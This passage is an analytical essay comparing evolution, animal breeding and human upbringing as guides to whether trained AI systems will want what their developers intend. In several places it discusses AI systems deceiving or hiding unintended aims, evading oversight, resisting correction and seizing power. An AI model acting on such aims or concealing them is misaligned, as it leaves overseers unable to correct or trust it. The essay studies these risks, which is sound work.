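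Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drew a much stronger conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, they predict that a highly capable AI would pursue something that looks pointless to us, and that human extinction would be a side effect. AI Frontiers (2025), in *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, describes their analogy with sucralose. Natural selection favoured people who enjoyed sugar because it supplied energy, and their descendants invented sucralose, a sweetener with no calories. Similarly, an AI trained to win people's approval might drug them into expressing happiness, or it might have a stranger preference, as far from human welfare as sucralose is from food.

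### Why selection produced proxies

Whether the human outcome is a guide to AI depends on what caused it. Yudkowsky and Soares begin with squirrels, whose ancestors had to survive the winter long before any of them could have understood what winter was. Those with a slight urge to bury nuts survived more often, so the urge spread. To store food as part of a plan to have offspring, a squirrel would need to understand cold, hunger, mating and the links between them. They think human taste has a similar history. A gene that linked pleasure to sugar was a small change, but a concept of nutrition would have taken many genes working together.

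Proxies also reduce the reasoning a brain has to do. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it shouldn't stub its toe, the child would have to work out that doing so slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Pain makes the child avoid the injury without that calculation, which leaves its brain free to plan. Our ancestors also could not have learned the goal of spreading their genes from experience, because nothing they saw or heard revealed that DNA existed. A brain that aimed at genetic fitness would have needed an inborn model of inheritance, specified entirely by the genome. Food and pain need much less specification because the senses detect them directly.

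These explanations fit the human outcome well, but the one about ignorance of the goal applies poorly to language models. Hubinger and colleagues themselves observed that machine learning seems to differ from evolution in this respect. The explanation about saving effort applies better. A system that developers reward for quick answers might do well with a rough shortcut, even if it could have worked out what they wanted.

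Ambiguity in the training data also carries over. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people's ratings of a chatbot's replies can fit "do what is helpful" and "do what makes people say you were helpful" equally well. The chatbot may understand both aims perfectly and still acquire the wrong one.

### Whether selection was for fitness

The writer Kaj Sotala objected to the first premise in 2023, arguing that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not itself the thing being selected. When soot blackened English cities, dark peppered moths became common because birds overlooked them, and when the air cleared, pale ones took over again. Biologists describe both changes as selection for higher fitness, although selection favoured a different colour each time.

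Breeding shows more clearly how fitness differs from the trait being selected for. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths has 100 of them, with 120 copies of a gene variant for pale wings and 80 copies of a variant for dark wings. The parents she picks are mostly pale, and together they carry 108 pale copies and 52 dark ones. If every parent has the same number of offspring, the pale variant's share rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent. The pale variant has the higher fitness, but the breeder was selecting for colour, and fitness only measures how strongly she selected.

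Sotala thinks human history looks similar. Selection favoured people who enjoyed sex, cared for children, sought status and liked good stories, and people still do all of these things. They sometimes choose work over children because humans have had several competing drives from the start. On this reading, developers who train an AI consistently towards one aim have less to fear than the argument implies.

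Defenders of the argument reply that wild moths differ from the breeder's moths. The breeder could have picked a colour at random, and moths of that colour would have had the most offspring. In the wild, dark moths spread because their colour helped them survive, so it is reasonable to treat survival and reproduction as the lasting criterion and colour as a means to it.

They also agree with Sotala that people have kept their old drives, but claim that the same drives now have different results. Some drives, such as the one to blink, amount to a fixed action, but curiosity and the fear of death leave the action open. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease. Then people with the same drives as their ancestors wiped out smallpox, which must have looked like entirely new behaviour. An AI with open-ended drives could likewise do things that nobody saw in training, even if what it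 wanted hadn't changed.

Sotala agreed that behaviour can lose its original purpose when circumstances change, but he rejected the further claim that human history gives strong reason to expect a trained system's behaviour to become unrecognisable.

### Whether people have abandoned it

Contraception is a less striking example than it first seems. Sotala pointed out that foragers limited their families long before modern contraceptives, sometimes by infanticide or neglect, and that they tend to have fewer children than farmers, who can put children to work. A desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children, because someone also had to want to look after them. In a 2022 survey he cited, only 22 per cent of people neither had children nor wanted any.

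In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell (2023) considers human evolution a successful example of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. He measures success by the number of copies of a species' genes, and puts humans above 10,000 on a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1. He compares complaining that people don't consciously pursue fitness to objecting to one detail of a design while ignoring how well the whole thing performs. He adds that if intelligence usually made species stop reproducing, we should find the ruins of clever species that died out, and as far as he knows there are none. This is weak evidence, because the ruins would also be missing if no other species had ever become clever enough to build anything.

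Several commenters objected to Cannell's choice of score. Selection within a species favours genes that increase their share of the next generation, whatever happens to the size of the population. Suppose gene A gives its carriers slightly more offspring than their neighbours, but every copy slightly lowers the fertility of the whole species. Gene A will spread even if the species dwindles, and a gene with the opposite effects will disappear. By that standard, a healthy couple who could raise eight children and choose to have two are doing badly. Cannell answered that the exact definition doesn't matter to his argument, since humans so far are not a failure on any reasonable one.

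In 2024, the researcher Katja Grace suggested that natural selection in the widest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including genes, ideas and rocks, and that humanity may do astonishingly well by this standard if it spreads to other galaxies. But survival is useful for almost any goal, so a species could survive without wanting anything that selection had favoured. An AI that outlived its makers would also do well by this standard, but its makers would probably not count that as success.

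Other writers look at what people want rather than how many people there are. Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, describes an offer in which you die now and your atoms are made into whatever would best spread your genes. A person who wanted genetic fitness above all else should be delighted. In *A lot of people want kids*, another page of the book's supplement, he and Yudkowsky note that sperm banks have to pay donors, whereas people who cared about fitness would pay the banks. They also imagine a safe treatment that prevents every illness by replacing all of a child's DNA with other molecular machinery. They expect many parents would be thrilled, which suggests that parents want healthy children and don't mind what happens to the genes.

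*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), an essay by a critic who shares some of the worry about AI, disputes that last example. "Gene" can mean either a stretch of DNA or a unit of heredity, whatever that unit is made of. If selection favoured copies of the molecule itself, it would favour animals that packed spare copies of their genome into every cell, and animals generally don't do this. Parents who changed the molecule but kept the inherited traits would therefore not be abandoning anything that selection favours. This answers the DNA example well but not the one about sperm banks, since a donor passes on traits as well as molecules.

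Much of the disagreement is about what to count, as the following table shows.

| What counts as success | How people are doing | The same question about an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Having many descendants | Very well so far | Has it gone on producing what its developers want? |
| Having as large a share of the next generation as possible | Poorly, given their opportunities | Does it produce as much of this as it could? |
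| Wanting children | Most people do, among other things | Does it care about its developers' aims at all? |
| Wanting genetic fitness for its own sake | Hardly anyone does | Are its developers' aims what it ultimately wants? |

Cannell and Soares can both be right, because Cannell is counting descendants and Soares is asking what people want. Both questions matter to a shop that uses an agent to handle refunds, even if the shop cares only whether customers get the right money. A good record, which is Cannell's kind of success, covers only the conditions the agent has faced so far. The agent's wants are evidence about how it will act when it gets an option it has never had before.

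Falling birth rates show how much can depend on the period considered. A commenter on Cannell's essay put the world average at 2.3 children per woman, a little above the 2.1 usually quoted for a stable population. If the figure fell to 1.4 and stayed there, each generation would be about two-thirds the size of the one before, and after five generations the population would be 13 per cent of its starting size. The decline might correct itself, because people with a stronger wish for children would leave more descendants, who would tend to share that wish. This correction would be slow and would require selection to continue. An AI's developers could count on something similar only if they could still retrain the system after it began to go wrong.

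### Whether training an AI resembles natural selection

Even if people have departed from what selection favoured, training may be too different from evolution for that to matter. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* says the main difference is what each process produces. Selection shapes a phenotype, the general form and tendencies of a kind of organism, and each individual then grows its own brain. A training run produces one particular AI. To make people want fitness, selection would have had to produce a genome that reliably gave every adult this abstract desire, whatever their upbringing. The AI equivalent would be to choose a network's layout and training settings, leave everything else to chance, and hope that any network trained that way would want the right things. No developer works like this, so evolution's failure is very weak evidence that developers will fail.

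Before Pope's dispute with Mowshowitz about sudden leaps in ability, he had argued in an essay about values that anyone who wants to know how a training process shapes what a system wants should look at how individual people come to value things, and hardly at all at evolution. His argument relies on an idea from statistics called screening off. A grandmother's genes influence her grandchild's eye colour, but anyone who already knows the child's own genes learns nothing more about it from the grandmother's. The child's genes screen off the grandmother's. Let V be a person's values, C the brain's way of learning together with its reward circuitry (the inborn parts that make some experiences pleasant and others painful), X the person's experience, and S the history of selection. Pope's claim is that

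P(V | C, X, S) = P(V | C, X).

Evolution affected a person's values only through that person's brain circuitry and experience, so once these are known, knowing about evolution doesn't help further in predicting the values. We can therefore learn from two separate relationships, one between genetic fitness and what people value, and the other between a particular person's circuitry and experience and what that person values. Pope gave five reasons for thinking that the second relationship, which holds within one person's life, is the better guide to AI.

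His first reason is that AI training is more like human learning than like natural selection, partly because training and learning both act on the mind and not on genes. A brain and a large neural network also each have far more adjustable parts than a genome. Experience with neural networks suggests that size strongly affects how a system learns, so he thinks large systems are better compared with other large systems.

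The second reason is that human learning provides more evidence. Billions of people have each learned their values under somewhat different conditions, but the human species evolved only once.

Pope's third reason addresses the objection that human minds are a tiny sample of possible minds. He agrees, but argues that evolution's single result is an even narrower sample, because individual people vary at least somewhat in their brains, reward circuitry and surroundings.

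Fourth, psychologists can study living people by watching children learn and sometimes by running experiments. Nobody can observe the conditions under which our ancestors evolved, and researchers are still unsure which pressures made humans intelligent.

The fifth reason is that evolution could not have succeeded. Selection works on differences between individuals, and our ancestors did not differ in how much they wanted inclusive genetic fitness, because none of them had the idea. A standard result in biology, the Price equation, makes this precise. If children resemble their parents on average, the change in the average of a trait z over one generation is

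Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where w is the number of surviving offspring an individual has, w̄ is its average, and Cov(w, z) measures how far people with more of the trait also have more offspring. Let z be the strength of a person's desire for genetic fitness. If z is zero for everyone, the covariance is zero and the average cannot move, however harsh the selection is. By contrast, an AI that already understands what its developers want can differ from one version to the next in how much it acts on that understanding, so training has something to work on.

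Pope argued that a person's values are fairly clearly related to what that person found rewarding earlier in life, which is much less alarming than the gap between fitness and human desires. He didn't claim that people are aligned with their own reward circuitry. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed someone they loved.

### What defenders reply

A good answer to Pope's fifth reason is that our ancestors had the concept of grandchildren, even though they had no concept of genetic fitness. Having many grandchildren matches fitness far more closely than eating sweet food does, and some of our ancestors presumably cared about it more than others. Selection still didn't produce people who arrange their lives around having as many grandchildren as possible, so ignorance of the goal cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps simpler drives worked better,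 as pain does for the child with the stubbed toe. In that case, a system that understands its developers perfectly could still end up with proxies for what they want.

Screening off works fully only for someone who knows a person's reward circuitry and experience, and nobody yet has a complete account of human reward circuitry. More importantly, screening off doesn't address how well someone could choose the circuitry to get the values they wanted, which is a question developers face whenever they choose a reward.

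Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, revises the analogy between evolution and AI training. He agrees with Pope that the two are too different for evolution to teach much beyond the basic point that a learned aim can differ from the outer one. He instead imagines Ev, a demigod who designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful way of learning and inborn drives, including pain at injury and pleasure in sugar. She tests them in Africa, finds that they do well, and leaves. Ev corresponds to a team of AI developers, and learning within a human life corresponds to AI training, which removes much of the mismatch that Pope complained about.

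When Ev returns in 2025, much of what she finds surprises her. People explore imaginary landscapes in video games without leaving the house, and some take drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. Byrnes attributes her surprise to people having changed their own surroundings. They kept making discoveries, which gave them options that nobody had in her tests. He thinks an AI that could keep learning and inventing without supervision might surprise its developers in the same way.

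Byrnes says that whether Ev would be pleased has no answer, because many different goals could have led her to the same design. This limits how pessimistic a conclusion the story can support, since a surprising outcome is not always harmful. Byrnes also acknowledges that developers can supervise their systems much more closely than Ev, who left for 100,000 years. The story is therefore mainly a warning about systems that work for a long time on problems their overseers can't follow, and it applies much less to an agent whose decisions someone reviews daily.

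Yudkowsky and Soares accept that evolution and training differ but think some of the differences make matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they put the human genome at about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and note that all the evolved instructions for building a brain had to fit in that space. Looking like a good friend helped our ancestors survive, and genes that made people into real friends were a simple way to achieve it. Training can adjust billions or trillions of numbers directly, so a network has room for a huge collection of friendly-sounding responses with no friendship behind them. If they are right, the direct changes to the mind that made Pope more hopeful also remove a pressure that helped to make people sincere. But a larger capacity only makes such a collection possible, and doesn't show that training would produce one rather than a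 general disposition to help.

One commenter on the 2026 essay offered a more modest defence that abandons the comparison. The commenter argued that evolution is just an example of a general fact: without studying a system further, nobody can infer much from a low loss (a good training score) about how it will behave elsewhere. The coding agent that passes its tests is another example.

This fallback claim is hard to dispute, and none of the objections to the analogy with evolution refutes it. But it is much weaker than what Yudkowsky and Soares need, because it leaves open which disposition training would produce. Hubinger and colleagues try to go further with a counting argument. Many objectives fit the training data and only one of them is the intended one, so they conclude that most optimisers that do well in training will have the wrong objective. If five objectives fitted equally well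 and training picked among them at random, it would pick the intended one 20 per cent of the time. But training favours some solutions over others for reasons that researchers only partly understand, and the counting argument leaves those reasons out.

### How many independent cases there are

Someone who wants a base rate from evolution has to decide what counts as a case. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, the pessimist says he keeps returning to human evolution because it is the only known example of an outer optimisation process that produced a general intelligence. This explains why the case attracts so much attention, but it also means that a reference class defined this way has only one known member.

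A single case is weak evidence about a rate. Suppose a forecaster considers every rate of divergence from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, then counts humans as one case of divergence. Her estimate for the next case rises from 50 to 67 per cent, but the 90 per cent range for the underlying rate still runs from 22 to 97 per cent. If she had started with an estimate of 10 per cent that carried as much weight as ten earlier cases, the human example would have raised it only to 18 per cent. Her estimate depends mostly on what she believed before she considered humans. She may also want to count humans as less than a full case of divergence, given how well they do on Cannell's measure.

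We could count billions of people as separate cases, but they share nearly all their genes and one evolutionary history, so they are not independent tests of whether selection makes a species want fitness. Other species are more independent, and many of them follow proxies for fitness. Beavers, for example, plug holes when they hear running water but ignore leaks that experimenters have silenced. But no beaver could have understood why a dam matters, so beavers are weak evidence about learners that can understand the goal.

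If each human drive is counted as a separate case, the record is mixed. The taste for sugar now often harms people's health, while thirst, the fear of falling and the care of infants still serve survival and reproduction quite well. If selection produced dozens of drives and only some of them now reduce fitness because of modern life, the human case looks like partial divergence from what selection favored. How bad a similar divergence would be in an AI depends on which of its drives failed and how much power it had at the time.

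Critics of the pessimistic argument point to the shortage of cases. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, objects that their arguments are not rooted in evidence and that they support their central claim with an analogy. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares the problem to forecasting war casualties. A forecaster could reasonably use past wars to predict casualties in the next one, but nobody would estimate losses in a current war that way when there are reports from the front. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that direct evidence about trained AI systems now outweighs evidence from evolution in the same way, and accepts only that a selected creature's goals can differ from the criterion that selected it.

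The human case establishes that a process can select strongly for one result and produce a capable mind that wants something else. But estimating how often this happens, and how often it leads to serious harm, would require many separately shaped learners and a record of how each behaved once its circumstances changed. Dogs and other bred animals come closer to providing such evidence, and people chose the traits they were bred for.

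## Animals bred by people

A dairy farmer who wants calmer cows breeds the calm ones and sells those that kick. She chooses which trait to select for, how the cows live, and who handles them. If the herd is still too nervous after ten years, she can change her selection criteria. AI developers make all of these choices when they design and repeat a training run, but nobody made them for our ancestors.

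The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, say that animals are domesticated if people control which of them reproduce. Most cats are only partly domesticated by this definition, because they choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich were answering the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued that competition among AI systems is a form of natural selection and will favour selfish ones. They reply that dog breeding also meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, since dogs vary, pass on their traits and differ in how many puppies they have. But a dog that bites people will often leave no puppies, so the same process can favour meekness. AI systems are domesticated in this sense as long as people decide which ones to release and build on.

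A domesticated system is not necessarily safe. Boudry and Friederich point out that people have bred some dogs to be vicious, and that an army could select AI systems for lethality. Breeding is therefore evidence about whether selection produces the traits the selector wants. It can reassure us about AI only if developers want good behaviour and select for it.

### Christiano's thought experiment

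The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for this class in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky. He called natural selection a relatively weak analogy for machine learning, mainly because developers can deliberately shape training. Animal breeding seemed to him a better analogy, and one that leads to "a different and much more tentative conclusion".

He imagined breeding humans for friendliness and corrigibility (a willingness to let others correct or stop you). He thought the resulting people would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the full range of current human behaviour. He also found it plausible that, if the smartest of the friendly people kept running the programme carefully, it would break down only very far beyond current human abilities.

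The second claim depends on the breeders improving along with the people they breed. Christiano expects something similar in AI, where developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually rises, so they don't need a disposition learned by a weak system to survive a sudden jump in ability. He has also argued that docility is an easier target than a complicated goal, and that developers can test a system in situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes call for different actions, a kind of test that evolution did not include.

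Nobody has run this breeding programme, so the claim is a judgement about what would happen. Christiano did not offer it as a general reassurance, and in the same list he agreed with Yudkowsky that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately taking control from humanity. He also accepted that, above some level of ability, systems with very different motives would all score well in training, because a good score helps a system keep its influence. Farm animals provide no experience of this problem, because they do not stay calm in order to be selected.

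### How breeding compares with gradient descent

Supporters of the breeding analogy think developers have more control over a network than breeders have over animals. A breeder has to wait for an animal with a useful variation, and can select only once per generation. Developers usually train a network by gradient descent, which makes small adjustments to the whole network after every batch of examples, so training should remove unwanted behavior faster than breeding does.

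Breeders also have to work through simpler traits, such as low fear, because a dog's genome contains no concept of what people want from a companion. A language model, however, already has a concept of what its developers want, so they can at least try to connect that concept to the model's behaviour during post-training.

The same supporters concede that learning in a human brain resembles gradient descent more closely than breeding does. They still find breeding informative because breeders can choose what to reward. Parents can't fully do this, since some children enjoy humiliating others even if their parents disapprove.

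Other differences make breeding look easier than training. A breeder starts with a familiar animal, and a few dozen generations leave most of it unchanged. Training starts with random weights and can produce something much stranger. Narrow fine-tuning of a language model also sometimes changes its behaviour in unrelated areas. The contrast is smaller in post-training, which starts from a network that has already learned a lot from human writing, but developers know much less about that network than a shepherd knows about dogs.

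### The Siberian foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Siberia. Lyudmila Trut, who later ran the project, described its first forty years in 1999. The experiment started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. An experimenter offered each pup food while trying to stroke it, and graded its response. The staff limited the foxes' contact with people so that any tameness would come from breeding rather than handling. Usually no more than 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females became parents.

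By the sixth generation, some pups were so eager for human company that the researchers added a new top grade, the "elite". These pups whimpered for attention and licked their handlers. Elite pups made up 18 per cent of the tenth generation, 35 per cent of the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent by the late 1990s.

The foxes also changed in ways that nobody had selected for. Trut reported a white patch on the head in about 12 per cent of the tame foxes, against less than 1 per cent of ordinary farm foxes. Some of the tame foxes had curled tails. The experiment became famous as a demonstration that selecting a wild animal for tameness alone also produces a set of physical changes.

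Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged that account in 2020. They traced the foxes' ancestry to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the nineteenth century. White patches and some friendly behaviour were already present there. The Siberian experiment therefore did not begin with wild foxes, and selection for tameness may not have caused all the physical changes.

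These doubts do less to weaken the result about tameness itself. Tameness kept rising for decades under selection, while a separate line that the researchers bred for aggression became more hostile. But the starting stock probably made the breeding easier, and the starting point may also make training AI easier. If a pretrained network has already learned friendly behavior from human text, developers may credit their post-training with more than it achieved.

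### Hens that harm their neighbours

Selecting for a trait can backfire when an animal's score depends on how it treats others. Caged hens peck one another, sometimes fatally, and a hen may lay more eggs because she has driven her neighbours away from the food. A breeder who selects the best layer in each cage may therefore be selecting for aggression.

*Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* separates the effect of an animal's genes on its own performance from their effect on its companions. Let D be a hen's inherited effect on her own laying, and S her inherited effect on the laying of each of her eight cage-mates. Her total contribution to the cage is T = D + 8S. If cage-mates are unrelated and the breeder picks the best individual layers, the average of T changes from one generation to the next in proportion to

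Cov(D, T) = Var(D) + 8 Cov(D, S).

Suppose hens are kept nine to a cage. Let D be a hen's genetic effect on her own egg production and S her genetic effect on the production of each cagemate. If Var(D) is 1 and Cov(D, S) is −0.2, good layers tend to harm their cagemates. When the breeder picks the best individual layers, the change in total egg production is proportional to Var(D) + 8Cov(D, S), which is −0.6, so production falls. If she picks whole cages by their combined output, the change is proportional to the variance of T = D + 8S, which can't be negative. With Var(S) at 0.1, Var(T) = 1 − 3.2 + 6.4 = 4.2. Selection now favours hens that lay well without injuring the others.

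The geneticist William Muir housed each family of hens in nine-bird cages and kept or rejected the family as a group, as *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes. Mortality fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth, about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone. Muir and his colleague James Craig also tested a commercial strain that breeders had selected on the laying of individual birds, and far more of those hens than of Muir's died in shared cages. The two strains also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't show exactly how much of the gap came from the method of selection.

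Experiments on other species had similar results. Selecting whole groups of flour beetles could raise or lower their population size, but selecting individual beetles could not. Leaf area in the small plant *Arabidopsis* also responded to selection on groups but not on individuals.

Group selection tends to work when groups are small and closely related, when members rarely move between them, and when failed groups leave no survivors to breed. *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* notes that most biologists think these conditions are rare in nature. A breeder, however, can impose them. Similarly, a shop that keeps whichever of its refund agents closes the most complaints may end up with one that passes difficult customers to the others, so it would do better to score the agents on their combined results.

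### Fast growth and bad legs

Broilers, the chickens that farmers raise for meat, show what can happen to a trait that selection neglects. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues gave the same feed to a 2005 commercial strain and two lines unselected since 1957 and 1978. At eight weeks the 1957 birds weighed about 0.9 kilograms, the 1978 birds 1.8, and the 2005 birds 4.2, so the breeders had got the growth they wanted.

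Many fast-growing birds could not walk properly. In a 2008 study, Toby Knowles and colleagues examined 51,000 broilers from 176 British flocks. At about 40 days old, 27.6 per cent walked poorly and 3.3 per cent could hardly walk at all. The main risk factors were connected with rapid growth, but lighting and feed also affected the result, so breeding was not the only cause. A lame bird can still reach slaughter weight, so breeders selecting for size probably had little reason to notice its legs.

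Breeders can reduce leg defects by selecting for better legs as well as for growth. In 2012 Dominic Kapell and colleagues analysed 25 years of records from lines that one breeding company had selected for both, and found that leg defects had become less common. A harmful side effect can therefore be corrected if breeders can measure it and think that correcting it is worth some loss of growth.

### What breeders fail to select

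In all three programmes, selection changed the trait that people measured, often within a few generations. The problems came from changes in traits they hadn't measured, although some of these changes, such as the foxes' white patches, were harmless. Three famous cases can't be used to estimate how often such side effects occur, because people remember striking successes and failures better than ordinary results.

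Critics of the breeding analogy think the unintended results of selection should worry AI developers. They cite pugs and bulldogs, which have the flat faces their breeders wanted but often struggle to breathe. They also point out that the deer tigers hunt see orange poorly, so selection could make tigers bright orange without spoiling their camouflage. If a training process similarly fails to detect some aspect of a system, that aspect can develop in a direction nobody intended. An AI could develop in many more unintended ways than a dog can, because its developers did not start with an animal they already understood.

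This argument shows that unmeasured traits can vary, but not that they will vary dangerously. Neural network training seems to favour simple solutions, and a general habit of helping people might be simpler than one with many exceptions. However, nobody has established that the simplest solution is the one developers want.

The visibility of the neglected trait also matters. Darwin, whom Boudry and Friederich quote, wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". A farmer can see that a chicken is lame, so she can select against lameness as soon as she decides to. She would have much more trouble selecting against a defect that appeared only when nobody was in the barn.

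### When the animal outgrows the breeder

No bred animal has understood its breeding programme well enough to interfere with it. Bulls and elephants are stronger than people, but they can't plan ways to evade human control, so a breeder who makes a mistake can usually remove the animal and try again. The record of animal breeding therefore doesn't cover the case that worries pessimists most, in which a system can stop people from correcting it.

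Some defenders of the evolution analogy make the related objection that a bred animal, such as a sheepdog, gains few new options. Technology gave people vastly more ways to satisfy their desires than their ancestors had, and an AI might go through a similar change, from answering questions as an assistant to being able to seize power and build its own technology. These defenders think the AI would then almost certainly find better ways to get what it wants without human oversight.

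They also doubt that anyone could test for it. Developers might increase an AI's power a little at a time, but that would be like testing a disloyal general by giving him one battalion after another, when he could wait until he had enough troops to win. Developers might instead fake a chance to take over, but a capable system might not believe it.

Christiano's proposal to train continuously helps with the gradual part of this change, because each increase in ability brings new evidence and another chance to correct the system. It helps less with the last step, when resistance first becomes likely to succeed. The defenders assume that what the system wants has little to do with oversight. A system that really wanted people to be able to correct it would lose something by escaping their control. Breeding for corrigibility is meant to produce that desire, but no animal experiment has shown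 whether the desire would last once the animal could do as it liked.

An animal bred for affection might still do something its breeders never wanted. Supporters of the breeding analogy themselves imagine dogs that become far more intelligent than people but keep a dog's psychology. The dogs' affection might lead them to replace us with ideal owners who played with them more.

Boudry and Friederich consider whether an AI that knew the selection criteria might hide its selfishness. They object that it would already need to be selfish to do so, so the argument risks assuming what it sets out to prove. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, who wanted selection to explain where selfishness comes from. It is less reassuring to developers, because an ordinary training error could produce an unintended aim, which a capable system might then conceal. Boudry and Friederich say their argument doesn't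 rule this out. They also agree that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without human supervision would be very dangerous. Such systems would be like feral animals, in that their makers' preferences would no longer determine which ones spread.

Breeding supports a fairly hopeful expectation for AI systems no more capable than their overseers, as long as the overseers can see the conduct that matters and keep selecting for it. Such systems will probably acquire the dispositions their developers select for, along with some faults in whatever the developers forgot to measure. Christiano extends this hope through the range of human ability and perhaps well beyond it, but the evidence from breeding covers only animals that could not understand what their breeders were doing. People can understand what their parents and teachers want from them, and they often know when nobody is watching.

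## People, upbringing and human text

People who compare AI systems with human beings may be making either of two claims. One is that children are a good guide because experience and reward shape a brain much as training shapes a network. The other is that language models resemble people because they learned from human writing. Evidence for one claim may not support the other, since a network can fit one without fitting both. A network that learned chess only by playing against itself would fit the claim about learning, even though its training included no human text. The claim about text would still apply to a network trained only to predict text, with no rewards or penalties for its behavior.

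The comparison with child-rearing is appealing because parents also have to shape a mind they can't write by hand, then let it act on its own. In *Presidential Column*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik proposes that people who worry about a robot's goals should look at caregivers such as parents and preschool teachers. The essay *Nature < Nurture for AIs* imagines an AI whose training matches a human childhood in every relevant way. It argues that, for a sufficiently capable AI, nurture (the training data and procedure) matters more than nature (the hardware and the learning algorithm). Pope's argument for studying within-lifetime learning instead of evolution also supports using human upbringing as the reference class. Researchers have counted outcomes for some of the people in this class.

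### How much upbringing explains

Twins give researchers a way to separate upbringing from inheritance. Identical twins have the same genes, fraternal twins are as closely related as ordinary siblings, and both kinds usually grow up in one home. Suppose that genes account for a share h² of the differences between people in some trait, and that the upbringing twins have in common accounts for a share c². If genetic effects simply add up, the correlation between identical twins (r_MZ) and the correlation between fraternal twins (r_DZ) should be

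r_MZ = h² + c² and r_DZ = h²/2 + c².

Solving for the two shares gives h² = 2(r_MZ − r_DZ) and c² = 2r_DZ − r_MZ.

*Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015) pooled virtually every twin study published between 1958 and 2012, covering 17,804 traits. The average correlation was 0.64 for identical twins and 0.34 for fraternal twins. By the standard twin-study formulas, genes account for 60 per cent of the differences between people and shared upbringing for 4 per cent. The estimates in the original studies averaged 49 per cent for genes and 17 per cent for upbringing, partly because researchers usually included shared upbringing in their models only when the correlations suggested that it mattered. Either way, about a third of the differences come from things that twins in one home don't share, including luck and measurement error.

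These averages mix character with traits such as height and weight. For temperament and personality, the most studied group of traits, most studies fit a pattern in which shared upbringing has no effect. The exceptions include religion, education and conduct disorder, which is persistent aggression and rule-breaking in young people. Conduct disorder is closer than most traits to what worries AI developers, so it would be wrong to conclude that upbringing is irrelevant to their concerns. But "shared upbringing" also covers the school and the neighbourhood, so these figures can't show how much of the effect comes from parents.

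Adoption studies avoid some of the assumptions behind the twin method. *Genetics and Learning* reports a correlation of about zero for the IQs of adopted children, compared with more than 0.8 for identical twins. This agrees with the twin results, but a child's IQ is weak evidence of whether the child is honest.

These figures measure the causes of differences between people, so they don't capture the effect of anything that every family provides. If every child in a country had enough to eat, food would explain none of the variation in height there, but a starved child would still be short. Nearly all the twins in these studies had a home and someone to look after them, and very few came from Africa or South America. Children who grew up in badly neglectful orphanages show that care can have a very large effect when it falls outside the usual range.

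The twin results suggest that children develop much the same personalities under many styles of parenting. A developer could take this as good news, since the details of training may not have to be exactly right either. But inconsistent parenting may do little harm because most of what makes a child decent is present at birth, in which case a developer who copied the parenting would be copying the less important part.

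### How often people turn out badly

Criminal records give one estimate of how often people turn out badly. *Childhood forecasting of a small segment of the population* (Caspi, Houts and colleagues, 2016) used a study that has followed about a thousand people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. By the age of 38, the fifth of the group with the most convictions had 97 per cent of the total. Violent crime can be even more concentrated. *The 1% of the population accountable for 63% of all violent crime* (Falk, Wallinius and colleagues, 2013) examined the records of 2.4 million Swedes and found that 1 per cent of them had 63 per cent of the violent convictions, about 170 times the rate of everyone else.

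These proportions look extreme partly because the researchers identified the worst offenders afterwards. A developer has to judge a system beforehand, so it is more useful to know how well people can identify future offenders in childhood. *Costs and longer-term savings of parenting programmes* cites a study in Christchurch, also in New Zealand, in which the 5 per cent of people with the most severe childhood conduct disorder later committed 21.7 per cent of all crimes. Their rate was about five times everyone else's, which is high but far below 170 times. The two figures cover different countries and different crimes, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much identifying offenders afterwards raises the ratio.

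Caspi and colleagues also tried to forecast adult outcomes from four childhood risk factors: poverty, maltreatment, low IQ and poor self-control. Given one person from the fifth with the most convictions and one from the rest, their model, which also included sex, would correctly identify which was which 77 per cent of the time. Maltreatment, which is part of a child's upbringing, predicted crime even after the researchers allowed for the other factors. But parents who mistreat their children also pass on their genes to them, and a study of this design can't separate the two influences.

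Convictions are also a poor measure of disposition, because they depend on opportunity and on getting caught. Psychopathy is a better measure. It is a personality marked by a lack of remorse, shallow emotions and deceitfulness, often behind a normal and even charming manner. Many people who have it never commit a crime. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 samples totalling 11,497 adults and put the rate at 4.5 per cent. The rate was 1.2 per cent with the checklist that most specialists regard as the best measure. Researchers designed that checklist for prisoners, and it gives more weight to a criminal past than some definitions do. Estimates for particular groups are much higher, including one of 21 per cent mentioned in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*.

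Psychopathy seems to be a matter of degree, so its rate depends on where researchers set the cutoff. A forecaster who wants a base rate for people with little concern for others could reasonably use 1 to 5 per cent.

### Children left alone with a toy

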